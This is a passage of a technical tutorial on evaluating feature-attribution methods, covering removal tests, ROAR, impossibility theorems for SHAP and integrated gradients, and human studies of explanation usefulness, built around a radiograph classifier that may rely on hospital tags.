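Even if the holes were perfectly disguised, retraining would address a different question from the engineer's. Suppose every film has the same tag printed in its upper and lower corners, half the films show pneumonia, and the classifier uses only the upper tag. It is 90% accurate with that tag and guesses without it. A rib and a patch of background give it no useful information. The table gives the accuracy after removing the top one or two features in each map's ranking, with ties broken at random.

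| Map | Original classifier, 1 removed | Original classifier, 2 removed | Retrained, 1 removed | Retrained, 2 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper tag only (correct) | 50% | 50% | 90% | 77% |
| Lower tag only (wrong) | 90% | 77% | 90% | 77% |
| Both tags, lower one first (wrong) | 90% | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The deletion test without retraining ranks the correct map first. ROAR gives the correct map the same score as the map that highlights the wrong tag, because a new network can learn from whichever tag remains. ROAR gives the highest score to the map that highlights both tags, even though the classifier uses only one of them.

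Hooker and colleagues knew that redundant features could hide a drop in accuracy, and they recommended removing different fractions of the pixels to look for a sudden drop. This can reveal that two features are interchangeable in the data, but not which one the original classifier uses.

The ROAR paper's validation experiment has a related problem. It used data with 16 features, all affected by a large shared disturbance, and only four contained a signal about the label. The experiment trained a linear model on all 16 features and then removed the 12 without the signal. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which the paper counts as an error of the deletion test because those features were uninformative. But the best linear model gives the 12 features nonzero weights to cancel the disturbance, so the trained model did rely on them. A retrained model stays accurate because it can cancel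 the disturbance using the remaining four. The deletion test therefore correctly showed that the original model needed the 12 features, even though ROAR was also correct in locating the label information in the other four.

Song and colleagues construct a case in which a map that reveals exactly which feature the model uses provably gets a worse ROAR score than a constant map that contains no information about the model.

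ROAR is still the right test for some tasks. If the engineer plans to blank out the tags and retrain, she needs to know whether the films still contain information that would let a new classifier learn the same shortcut, perhaps from the scanner's contrast settings.

### Testing the metrics

Tomsett and colleagues tested whether the scores from removal tests are reliable enough to compare methods. They scored the maps that four attribution methods and an edge detector produced for one CIFAR-10 network on all 10,000 test images. They removed pixels in both orders, replaced them with either the average colour or random colours, and calculated the one-at-a-time faithfulness score.

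When the most relevant pixels were removed first, gradient times input came top if they were replaced with the average colour, and SHAP came top if they were replaced with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition came top and gradient times input came last. An edge detector ignores the classifier, but it gives low scores to large plain areas. Replacing those areas with the average colour does little damage, so any method that traces edges scores well on this version of the test.

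They borrowed a measure of agreement from psychological testing, treating each image as a judge that ranks the methods. Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement between judges, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

The agreement score is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than chance. Researchers often treat rankings with a score below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest score in the study was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which ranked in about the same place for most images. Which maps counted as good also depended on the metric. For maps from the same method, the correlation between faithfulness and most-relevant-first deletion scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.34.

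Some of this disagreement may be legitimate. If one method is better on frogs and another on ships, an accurate metric would rank them differently on the two sets of images. The two removal orders also test different properties. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, associates deleting the most relevant features first with the correctness of an explanation, and deleting the least relevant first with its completeness. But even if the metric is accurate, a low alpha means the method with the best average score may not be the best one for the engineer's next film. Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network and present their results as showing that metrics *can* be unreliable.

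A metric therefore needs its own validation before anyone uses it to rank methods. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) did this by making six versions of a reasonable map, with noise replacing increasing shares of it, from none to all. A sound metric should rank the versions from least to most noise. For GradCAM maps on the CIFAR-100 photographs, removing the most relevant pixels first ranked them almost backwards. On a scale from −1 (an exact reversal) to 1 (a perfect ranking), plain deletion scored −0.81 and ROAR −0.99. Removing the least relevant pixels first gave a perfect ranking in the same setting.

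Zheng and colleagues propose fine-tuning the network once on randomly masked images and then removing only limited, random portions of the highlighted area. This test recovered the right order in three of their four main image experiments and scored 0.60 in the fourth. It improves on both older tests, but it evaluates a fine-tuned copy rather than the network the engineer will release.

The engineer can test a metric on a classifier she has trained to rely only on the tag. She draws one map that highlights the tag and another that highlights the lungs, adds an edge map and a noise map, and makes a blurred copy of each. If the metric doesn't rank the tag map first, or if it ranks the blurred lung map above the original, she shouldn't use it to choose between real explanation methods.

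### What to record and what to claim

The result of a removal test is hard to interpret without these details:

- **Replacement value.** Give the results for at least two, since the winner may change.
- **Patch size.** Tomsett and colleagues removed single pixels, each about 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 picture. The same share of a 224 by 224 film is a patch of about 7 by 7 pixels. Removing scattered single pixels from a large film may leave the letters of the tag readable.
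- **Order.** State whether the most or least relevant features went first, how many were removed, and whether the ranking kept the signs of the attributions.
- **Control.** Include an edge detector and random patches with sizes and shapes like those in the maps. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), SHAP's average insertion score was below that of a random order, which a table without the control would have hidden.

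The tests then support different claims:

| Test | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Deletion, most relevant first | Replacing these features in this way changes this classifier's output more than replacing the control features |
| Deletion, least relevant first | The features left in place are enough to maintain the output |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | Replacing this feature alone changes the output by this much |
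| Remove and retrain | The removed features contained label information that a new network couldn't recover from the rest of the image |

None of these tests shows how the network computes its output internally, as *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out for insertion and deletion. A good score also doesn't replace the randomisation tests, which can rank methods in nearly the opposite order. Good deletion and insertion scores are weaker evidence for a method trained on those scores, such as the one in *Learn to Rank*, than for other methods.

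For the engineer's question about swapped tags, the best replacement is another hospital's tag, because the classifier's training images included such tags but not grey squares.

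## What attributions provably cannot tell, and the direct-query baseline

The engineer can swap one hospital's tag for another and rerun the classifier to learn how the swap affects that film, without a saliency map. She might not have been able to learn this from a map. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that for a family of methods that includes integrated gradients and SHAP, any way of reading the attributions can be no better than guessing. The proof applies to whole classes of models and doesn't show how often the problem arises in trained networks.

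### One feature, two models

The smallest example has one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Take the models

$$f(x)=x,\qquad g(x)=3x-2x^2 .$$

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. The two points are a distance of 1 apart, so integrated gradients is the average slope between them, which is 1 for $f$ and $\int_0^1(3-4\alpha)\,d\alpha=1$ for $g$. At the input, however, the slope is $+1$ for $f$ and $-1$ for $g$. A slightly larger $x$ would raise the output of $f$ and lower that of $g$, but a reader can't tell this from the attributions because they are the same.

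Two queries settle it. At $x = 1.1$, $f$ rises to 1.1 and $g$ falls to 0.88. The size of the step matters. Between 0.5 and 1, $g$ rises from 1 to 1.125 and falls back to 1, so comparing only those two points would suggest that $x$ makes no difference there.

### Complete and linear methods

A method is complete if its scores always sum to the output minus the baseline output. Let $\Phi_j$ be the attribution of feature $j$, and let $X$ be a draw from a baseline distribution, which may be a single baseline input. Then

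$$\sum_j\Phi_j(f,x)=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)] .$$

The theorem also needs linearity, feature by feature. If a model adds up separate functions of each feature, $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$, then feature $j$ must get the attribution that $f_j$ would get as a model on its own. For such a model, the two properties together leave a method no freedom:

$$\Phi_j(f,x)=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)] .$$

Integrated gradients qualifies because the slope of an additive model in direction $j$ depends only on $f_j$, so adding up the slopes gives the change in $f_j$ between baseline and input. SHAP qualifies because revealing feature $j$ changes the average output by $f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$, whichever other features are already revealed. However, most software estimates SHAP by sampling, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the popular KernelSHAP estimate equals the exact values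 only in the limit of infinitely many samples.

Linearity often means only that the attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their attributions, which is too weak a condition here. Suppose a method for two features gives feature 1 the model's slope in that direction and gives feature 2 the rest of the total. This method is complete and, in the weaker sense, linear, yet the slope can be read directly from feature 1's attribution. It violates the feature-by-feature condition because feature 2 can get credit in a model that ignores it.

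Conditional SHAP also breaks the condition, so the proof doesn't cover it. It fills in the hidden features with values that tend to accompany the known ones. If two features are always equal and the model uses only the first, conditional SHAP splits the credit evenly between them.

### The task as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues turn a task into a choice between two hypotheses about the model. For example, the first might be that a slightly darker tag leaves the pneumonia score the same or lowers it, and the second that it raises the score. A decision rule reads the attributions and picks a hypothesis, perhaps with some randomness. Two numbers describe how well it does:

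- Sensitivity is the probability that the rule picks the second hypothesis when it is true, taking the model in the class for which this probability is lowest.
- Specificity is the same for the first hypothesis: the lowest probability of picking it among the models for which it is true.

A person who ignores the attributions and picks the second hypothesis with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1-p$. The main theorem is that no rule for reading a complete and linear method can do better:

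$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity} .$$

This holds under two further conditions. First, the hypotheses must concern the model's behaviour in some region around the input, and part of the baseline distribution must lie outside that region. Second, the model class must be rich enough to contain, for each hypothesis, models that satisfy it inside the region and take compensating values elsewhere.

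Linear models fail the second condition. With one feature, dividing the attribution by the distance from the baseline gives the slope, which is the same everywhere. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, neural networks easily satisfy the condition.

The idea of the proof fits in four steps.

1. Take additive models, for which the attribution of feature $j$ must be $f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$.
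2. Near the input, shape one model so that the first hypothesis is true and another so that the second is true. Give both the same output at the input.
3. Away from the input, raise or lower each $f_j$ until its average is the same in both models. Suppose the new shape near the input has raised the average by 0.2, and 80% of the baseline distribution lies elsewhere. Lowering the function there by 0.25 on average cancels the rise.
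4. The attributions are now identical, so any rule picks the second hypothesis with the same probability $q$ for both models. Its sensitivity is at most $q$ and its specificity at most $1-q$.

Step 4 is the invariance argument. The theorem adds a recipe for building the counterexample pair of models for every complete and linear method at once, including methods nobody has invented yet.

### Local behaviour, recourse and spurious features

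The one-feature example concerns local behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the same reasoning to algorithmic recourse, where a person wants to know what to change after an unfavourable decision. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives an example in which a model scores applicants by $g(x)=x_1-x_2^2$ and one applicant has the features $(16,4)$. If the second feature is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, the average of its square is 13, and its Shapley value (the exact quantity behind SHAP) is $-16+13=-3$. If it is instead spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the Shapley value is $+12$.

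The applicant, the model and the slope of $-8$ are the same in both cases. An applicant who raised the feature to 5 because of the $+12$ attribution would see the score drop from 0 to $-9$. The attribution correctly compares the applicant with other people, but the applicant wanted to know how changing the feature would affect their own score.

For spurious features, the two hypotheses are that the model uses the feature and that it ignores it. Suppose the radiograph classifier adds 0 to the pneumonia score for hospital A's tag, 2 for B's and $-2$ for C's, and each tag appears on a third of the films. On a film from hospital A, the SHAP value of the tag is 0 minus the average of 0, 2 and $-2$, which is 0. But the model does use the tag, since replacing A's tag with B's raises the score by 2.

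Averaging over many films helps here because the tag's SHAP values on films from B and C are 2 and $-2$, but it doesn't always help. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, construct a model that clearly depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero at every point in the data. Their example lies on a ring. The table gives a smaller example with the same property. It shows a model's output for two features, and the data consist of the four cells in bold, all equally common.

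| | $x_2=0$ | $x_2=1$ | $x_2=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1=0$ | −3 | **1** | −3 |
| $x_1=1$ | **0** | 0 | **0** |
| $x_1=2$ | 3 | **−1** | 3 |

When $x_2$ is 1, moving $x_1$ from 0 to 2 changes the output from 1 to $-1$. With two features, the SHAP value of $x_1$ is the average of its effect when revealed first and its effect when revealed second. At the point $(0,1)$, revealing $x_1$ first changes the average output from 0 to $-1$, and revealing it second changes that average from 0 to 1, so the effects cancel and the SHAP value is zero. They also cancel at $(2,1)$, and both are zero at the other two points. *Null importance* (2026) observes more generally that a Shapley value of zero doesn't imply zero contribution, since a feature may help in some combinations and hurt in others.

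The problem is that SHAP uses the five cells that never occur in the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing SHAP, so that these combinations do occur. At $(0,0)$ the SHAP value of $x_1$ is $-2$, and its average size over the shuffled data is 0.5. They prove that after shuffling, a small average size means the feature has little effect on the output, and that this holds for KernelSHAP even if its estimates are poor. Shuffling individual pixels would produce static, but if the engineer treats the tag as one feature and the rest of the film as another, shuffling swaps tags between films.

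This positive result is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the theorem concerns attributions at a single input, while the result relies on attributions at many inputs to answer one question about the whole model.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that, for a concretely defined task, repeated model evaluations can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. A question about one stated change to one input takes two evaluations, one before the change and one after.

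The engineer wants to know whether exchanging tags would change the decision on more than 1% of films. Suppose she draws 300 films at random, gives each another hospital's tag, and sees no decision change. If the true rate were 1% or higher, she would get this result at most $0.99^{300}\approx5\%$ of the time. The test takes 600 evaluations. Integrated gradients for the same films, at 50 steps each, would take 15,000 gradient evaluations, and she would still have to interpret 300 maps.

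Direct querying takes many evaluations when the question covers many possible changes. Testing every combination of 10 features, each present or absent, takes 1,024 evaluations. Testing 20 features takes about a million, and 30 takes over a billion. For a question about behaviour throughout a neighbourhood, the tester also needs a limit on how fast the output can change between the points she has tried. Testing every combination of just three values for each of 10 features takes $3^{10}=59{,}049$ evaluations, and each further feature triples the number.

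Some people, such as patients and loan applicants, can't query the model. They typically get one decision and perhaps one explanation, so the theorem matters most to them. The engineer can query the model as much as she likes, but she first needs a feature to test. A map that draws her attention to a tag she might otherwise miss in the corner of the film could be worth having, even if it can't tell her whether editing the tag would change the prediction.

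A direct query also describes the classifier, not the disease. A good classifier might use the brightness of an empty background patch to correct for the film's exposure, much as the linear model in the ROAR experiment used features without a signal to cancel a shared disturbance. Editing the background then changes the score, although the background is unrelated to pneumonia. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such features suppressor variables, and lists SHAP, integrated gradients, LIME and counterfactual explanations among the methods that give them weight. The query answers the engineer's question correctly, since the classifier does use the background, but the result does not show that the background is a sign of disease or that the classifier has learned a bad shortcut.

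### Worst cases and trained networks

Sensitivity and specificity in the theorem are worst cases over a class of models. The theorem therefore shows that the method fails on some models in the class, but the engineer's classifier may not be one of them.

How much this matters depends on which models people use in practice. Take models of the form $ax+bx^2$, with $a$ and $b$ drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. With baseline 0 and input 1, the attribution is $a+b$ and the slope at the input is $a+2b$. The two have the same sign about 90% of the time, far better than guessing. Replacing $x^2$ with $x^{10}$ lets the models bend much more sharply near the input. The attribution is still $a+b$, but the slope becomes $a+10b$, and the signs match only about 78% of the time. Nobody knows what distribution describes trained networks, so neither figure applies to them.

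That makes experiments on trained networks important. In experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues on recourse and spurious features, SHAP and integrated gradients often did little better than guessing. The paper reports the results as curves of sensitivity against specificity rather than as summary figures.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports more mixed results. It applies SHAP to features that a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting a network's internal activity into separate components, has found in a text-processing network. It then compares the attributions with measured causal effects. The score is the chance that a feature involved in a change ranks above one that isn't, so 0.5 is guessing. SHAP scored 0.792 when the researchers inserted sentiment words, but only 0.520 and 0.509 in two tests where they deleted such words, even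 though the classifier reading those features registered the deletion correctly in 77% of pairs. The paper suggests that a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

So a complete and linear method can give useful information about a trained network and still fail on a closely related question about it. The theorem is a good reason to test each question separately, but it doesn't justify rejecting SHAP for all of them.

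### Methods outside the theorem

The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. In the one-feature example it gives $+1$ and $-1$, which is what the user wanted to know. The theorem also doesn't cover SmoothGrad, GradCAM or LIME. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* treats eight common methods, including the gradient, LIME and integrated gradients, as simple local approximations to the model that differ in the neighbourhood they cover and how they measure error. On this view, the user should pick a method whose neighbourhood matches the question.

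But escaping this theorem is no guarantee. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be. Start with every function in some class that gives the observed output at the input, then keep only those that would also have produced the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less able to fit random labels on $n$ sampled points, an ability measured by Rademacher complexity $R_n$:

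$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}})<R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}) .$$

If the user knows only that the model is differentiable and bounded, the gradient is not informative. Someone could alter any such function in a tiny region around the input to give it any gradient there, without changing its values at the sampled points.

SHAP uses much more of the input space, so its failure on decision trees of unlimited depth is more surprising. The SHAP values at an input depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with the input. A deep enough tree can fit any sample of points with regions so small that they contain no point sharing a coordinate with the input.

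Both methods become informative when the models are simpler. For SHAP, limiting the depth of the trees is enough. For the gradient, there must be a limit on its size and on how fast it changes. Alternatively, the developer can keep the complex model and certify that the explanation is stable around the input. In the one-feature example, suppose the developer of $g$ certifies that its slope changes by at most 4 per unit of $x$ near the input. The slope there is $-1$, so between 1 and 1.1 the output must change by

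$$-0.1\pm\tfrac12(4)(0.1)^2,$$

which is between $-0.12$ and $-0.08$. The user now knows that the output falls. Without the certificate, a slope of $-1$ at the input is compatible with a rise at 1.1.

Günther and colleagues therefore find it hard to imagine that, without such additional information, current methods of this kind could satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Their argument is strong when someone receives a single explanation and knows nothing else about the model.

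This definition of informativeness is too limited to judge explanations in general. A gradient that is uninformative by this definition still gives the correct slope at the input, which is sometimes all we need to know. An explanation also counts as informative however small the reduction in complexity, so an informative explanation isn't necessarily useful.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a similar name, deals with a different problem. Suppose the tag and the scanner's contrast are nearly interchangeable as predictors, and retraining produces one classifier that relies more on the tag and another that relies more on the contrast. A faithful ranking has to change between the two classifiers, so no ranking of all the features can be both faithful and stable. The engineer therefore has reason to repeat her tests after retraining, whichever method she uses.

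### When the total difference is the question

In the one-feature example, an attribution of 1 is still correct as a measure of how much the output changed between the baseline and the input. Completeness guarantees this, so the theorem is not a problem for users who care about the total difference, but they do have to choose the baseline carefully. For the model $x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, integrated gradients gives each feature one half if the baseline is $(0,0)$. If the baseline is $(1,0)$, $x_2$ gets all the credit because $x_1$ hasn't changed.

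The engineer can use this by choosing the same film with another hospital's tag as her baseline. The two images differ only in the pixels of the tag, so every other pixel gets an attribution of zero, and the attributions inside the tag sum to exactly the change in score that the swap causes. She could get that sum by running the classifier twice, once on each image. The map takes more computation, so it is worth making only if she also wants to know how integrated gradients divides the change among the strokes of the tag.

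## Testing whether people do the task better with the explanation

An explanation method can pass automatic tests without helping the engineer decide whether to release the radiograph classifier. GradCAM, for example, passes the weight randomisation test but made almost no difference when people judged whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), people who saw GradCAM maps with the classifier's confidence were right 72.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for those who saw only the confidence.

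One possible reason is that the explanation repeats something the user already has. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) makes this point about networks that average each of their last feature maps over all positions before computing the class score. With feature maps $A^k$, weights $w_k$, a constant $b$ and $Z$ positions, the score is

$$S_c=b+\sum_k w_k\Big(\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}\Big)=b+\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_kA^k_{ij}\Big).$$

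The last bracket is the class activation map, a close relative of GradCAM. Its average is the class score minus a constant, so a map that is bright overall adds no evidence for a high pneumonia score. The map does show where the score came from, but that helps only if the user can tell a good location from a bad one. The same paper reports that maps changed between hospitals but didn't identify the classifier's errors. For the convolutional network, the relation between how plausible a map looked and whether the prediction was correct reversed from one hospital to another. A radiologist who had learned to distrust odd-looking maps at one hospital could therefore distrust the wrong maps at the next.

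People may also misread a faithful map, or read it correctly and not act on it. Only a study with people can detect these problems.

### Why ratings don't measure help

Many studies ask participants what they think of an explanation. In *DEXTER* (2025), 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged how well visual explanations aligned with what a classifier attended to. Their answers can show whether the explanations seem to match the classifier, but not whether the explanations would help anyone catch a defective one.

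Another problem with trust ratings is that more trust is an improvement only if it is warranted. Suppose a map raises the engineer's trust from 3 to 4 on a five-point scale whether or not the classifier relies on the hospital tag. A study of trust would count both cases as successes, even though the map has made her more likely to release a bad classifier when it does rely on the tag. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) also separates trust from understanding, since a user may trust an AI system more after seeing an explanation without understanding how the system works.

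In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked participants to rate how well each explanation revealed the reasons for a model's behaviour. The ratings did not appear to predict how much the explanations helped participants anticipate that behaviour. Participants rated a combination of four kinds of explanation among the best, but it didn't clearly improve their predictions.

### What participants can do instead

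A study can measure help by giving participants a task with a right answer.

| Outcome | What participants do | Source of the right answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | Say what the model will output for a new or edited input | The model's actual output | People may predict well and still miss a defect |
| Checking one prediction | Accept or reject the model's label | The true label | People may already know the answer |
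| Finding a defect | Say whether the model is fit for use, and why | A planted bug | Other clues may reveal the bug |
| Improving the model | Suggest features to remove, or correct the explanations | Test accuracy before and after the fix | The gain also depends on the retraining method |

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, the 2021 proposal for a shared collection of buggy models, describes several versions of the last two tasks. Participants might assess one buggy model, or choose between two similarly accurate models, only one of which has a bug. They might also suggest fixes, or search the training data for contaminated examples. Choosing between two models is easier than the engineer's job, because she has no second classifier to compare hers with.

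The proposal also criticises studies for showing participants only examples that contain the bug. To illustrate, its researchers removed every negative review containing "movie" from a set of film reviews. A model trained on the remaining reviews learned to treat "movie" as a sign of praise, and its accuracy on test reviews with that word fell to 47.5%, about the same as guessing. But fewer than 3.3% of the reviews contained the word, so someone picking reviews at random would have to read about 90 for a 95% chance of seeing one that did. In the proposal's examples, the highlighted words made the bug easy to notice in reviews containing "movie" but impossible to detect in the rest.

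A study for the engineer should therefore let participants choose which films to inspect, or give them a random sample, and record how long they take to find the tag. If the tester shows them only tagged films, the study measures how well they interpret the evidence once someone else has found it.

### Predicting what a model will do

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of models that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or classified people as earning more or less than $50,000 a year.

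In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predicted the output for an edited version of the input. This resembles the engineer's question about replacing one hospital's tag with another.

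Four features of the design prevent people from scoring well for the wrong reasons:

- The students never saw an explanation of the input they had to predict. LIME's explanation included the predicted probability, which would have given them the answer.
- They made predictions without explanations first, which provided a baseline.
- The researchers balanced the inputs by whether the model was right. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who knows the true labels can predict it with 90% accuracy while learning nothing about it. With a balanced set, the same strategy gets 50%.
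- The students had to predict every output, so a method couldn't benefit from explaining only a few easy cases.

Few of the explanations helped. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 20 points. A method that compares inputs with typical examples, or prototypes, raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by about 10 points. No method significantly improved accuracy on the film reviews.

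Even the two positive results are uncertain. Hase and Bansal report 20 comparisons, covering five methods, two types of data and two types of test. If no method had any effect, we would still expect about one of the 20 to be significant at the 5% level. The prototype method also comes with its own classifier, so the engineer couldn't use it to explain a classifier that has already been trained.

Another weakness is that every student saw explanations before making the second set of predictions, so some of the improvement could have come from studying the examples twice. A group that studied them twice without explanations would have shown how much. Practice probably didn't help much, since several changes were close to zero. But the confidence intervals were wide, so the other methods may still have helped moderately.

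How well the engineer predicts the classifier's outputs is also only an indirect measure of how much the explanation helps, because the engineer can run the classifier. Prediction matters more for people who can't run it, such as loan applicants.

### Attribution maps and similar training images

Nguyen and colleagues studied the second outcome in the table. Each participant saw a photograph with the classifier's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a map from GradCAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that most support the predicted class. Others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class.

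One group saw maps from a salient-object detector, which highlights the most noticeable object in a photograph without using the classifier. The detector serves the same purpose as the edge detector in earlier tests. If its maps help people as much as GradCAM's do, the benefit may come from highlighting the object rather than from explaining the classifier.

The study included 320 lay participants, divided between ordinary ImageNet categories and dog breeds. These are their average scores:

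| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with the training images than with GradCAM or the salient-object detector. On dog breeds, they did significantly worse with the training images or extremal perturbation than with the model's confidence alone. The training images may have hurt because these similar images always came from the predicted breed. Someone who can't tell two breeds apart might take three photographs of the wrong breed as confirmation that the prediction was right.

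A third of the images had correct labels, a third had ordinary errors, and a third were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered them slightly to fool the classifier. If each participant saw this mixture, someone who always rejected the label would have scored 67%, higher than every group in the dog-breed column. The low scores therefore suggest that people accepted too many wrong labels.

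The results for unaltered photographs are more favourable to heatmaps. Nguyen and colleagues weighted these results to match the original ImageNet data. A rule that accepted labels above a confidence threshold was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence reached 84.8%, and those who also saw a heatmap reached roughly 87% to 89%. But the salient-object detector produced a gain in this range too, so the improvement isn't good evidence that explaining the classifier helped.

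In the same study, people's performance correlated poorly with three automatic measures of how well a map overlaps the labelled object. A map scores well on these measures if it covers the object, but that can't help much if the user has already seen the dog and doesn't know its breed.

### Fifty-four people and five dog classifiers

In their 2020 debugging study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw four dogs at a time, with the predicted breeds and attribution maps. They rated whether the classifier was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. More than 80% reported some experience with machine learning.

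One classifier was sound and another had learned to rely on backgrounds, because every training picture of a breed had the same kind of scene behind the dog. Chihuahuas, for instance, always appeared against blue sky. The median ratings were:

| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |

With the gradient and SmoothGrad, people were much less willing to recommend the defective classifier than the sound one. With integrated gradients, the median ratings were the same for both classifiers, and the average was slightly higher for the defective one (3.05) than for the sound one (2.81). This is surprising because all three methods gave weight to the background in the paper's automatic tests.

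Most participants said that the defective classifier's maps didn't highlight the part of the image they expected, but some recommended the classifier anyway. A study that asked only whether people noticed something odd would have missed this.

There was no group without maps, so it is hard to say how much the maps contributed. The defective classifier's test pictures also had the planted backgrounds, so an observant participant might have become suspicious of the pictures themselves. The reported statistical tests compare the three kinds of map for each classifier, not the sound classifier with the defective one.

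The other defects were easier to spot. One classifier had a re-initialised top layer and another had learned from completely random labels. In the last condition, the normal classifier was given images of breeds outside its ten options, so every label was wrong. Participants rejected all three, relying mainly on the predicted labels.

A classifier that picks at random among ten breeds labels at most one of four dogs correctly about 95% of the time. Anyone who recognises a pug can reject such a classifier without looking at the map, so these conditions couldn't test whether the maps help.

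To avoid this, a tester should choose images on which the sound and defective classifiers make the same predictions with similar confidence. The engineer's study would use films that both the tag-reliant classifier and its bug-free twin label correctly.

### Two hundred people, some of them warned

In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues added two of the missing comparisons. They randomly assigned 200 participants to a group that knew about possible spurious signals or a blinded group that didn't. They also included a control condition in which people saw only the predictions, while the other participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV concept scores or influential training examples. All participants used the same five-point scale.

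| Shown to participants | Blinded, sound | Blinded, spurious | Warned, sound | Warned, spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Among blinded participants, all three explanations lowered the median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3, and these differences from the control condition were statistically significant. Chance alone would rarely produce such differences, but a median of 3 is only the middle of the scale and doesn't show that participants rejected the model. If a company withheld models with a median rating of 2 or lower, it would have withheld the spurious model only in the condition with TCAV and a warning.

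The ratings of the sound model are just as important. People who saw influential training examples without being warned gave both models a 3, so the examples seem to have made them more cautious without helping them tell the models apart. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the median rating was one point lower for the spurious model than for the sound one, which is some evidence that these methods help even without a warning.

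The warning lowered TCAV users' median ratings by one point for both models, so the gap between the models stayed the same. Their rating of 2 may therefore reflect greater suspicion in general as well as better use of the concept scores. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to tell these two causes apart.

Thirty of the participants were machine-learning researchers, 21 were practitioners, and 52 were unfamiliar with the field. The study is therefore better evidence about a mixed group than about people who, like the engineer, debug models for a living.

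### Separating suspicion from discrimination

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates how well people distinguish two kinds of case from how willing they are to accept either. Let $D$ be the share of defective classifiers that people reject and $S$ the share of sound ones. With $z$ the function that turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5)=0$, the two measures are

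$$d'=z(D)-z(S),\qquad c=\tfrac12\big[z(D)+z(S)\big].$$

A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $c$ means more willingness to accept. In this invented example, both maps raise defect detection by the same amount:

| Group | Rejects defective | Rejects sound | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Map A | 65% | 35% | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| Map B | 65% | 20% | 1.23 | −0.23 |

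Map A only makes people more suspicious, and they could have got much the same result without it by rejecting classifiers more readily. Map B helps them tell defective classifiers from sound ones. The two maps would score equally in a study that included only defective classifiers.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

*When more precision is worse* (2026) gives further reason to doubt that people will recognise a defect when an explanation reveals it. Participants evaluated AI models from concept-based explanations, and didn't seem to care whether an explanation suggested that the AI had used the background of a scene. The study concludes that such explanations might not let people draw valid inferences about what a model represents internally. Participants may instead have seen nothing wrong with using the background. The engineer's tag is a clearer case, since anyone in medicine knows that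 a printed label isn't a symptom.

But medical expertise may not be enough. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* cites a randomised study in which clinicians worked with a systematically biased model. The model made their decisions worse, and showing them explanations did not offset the harm.

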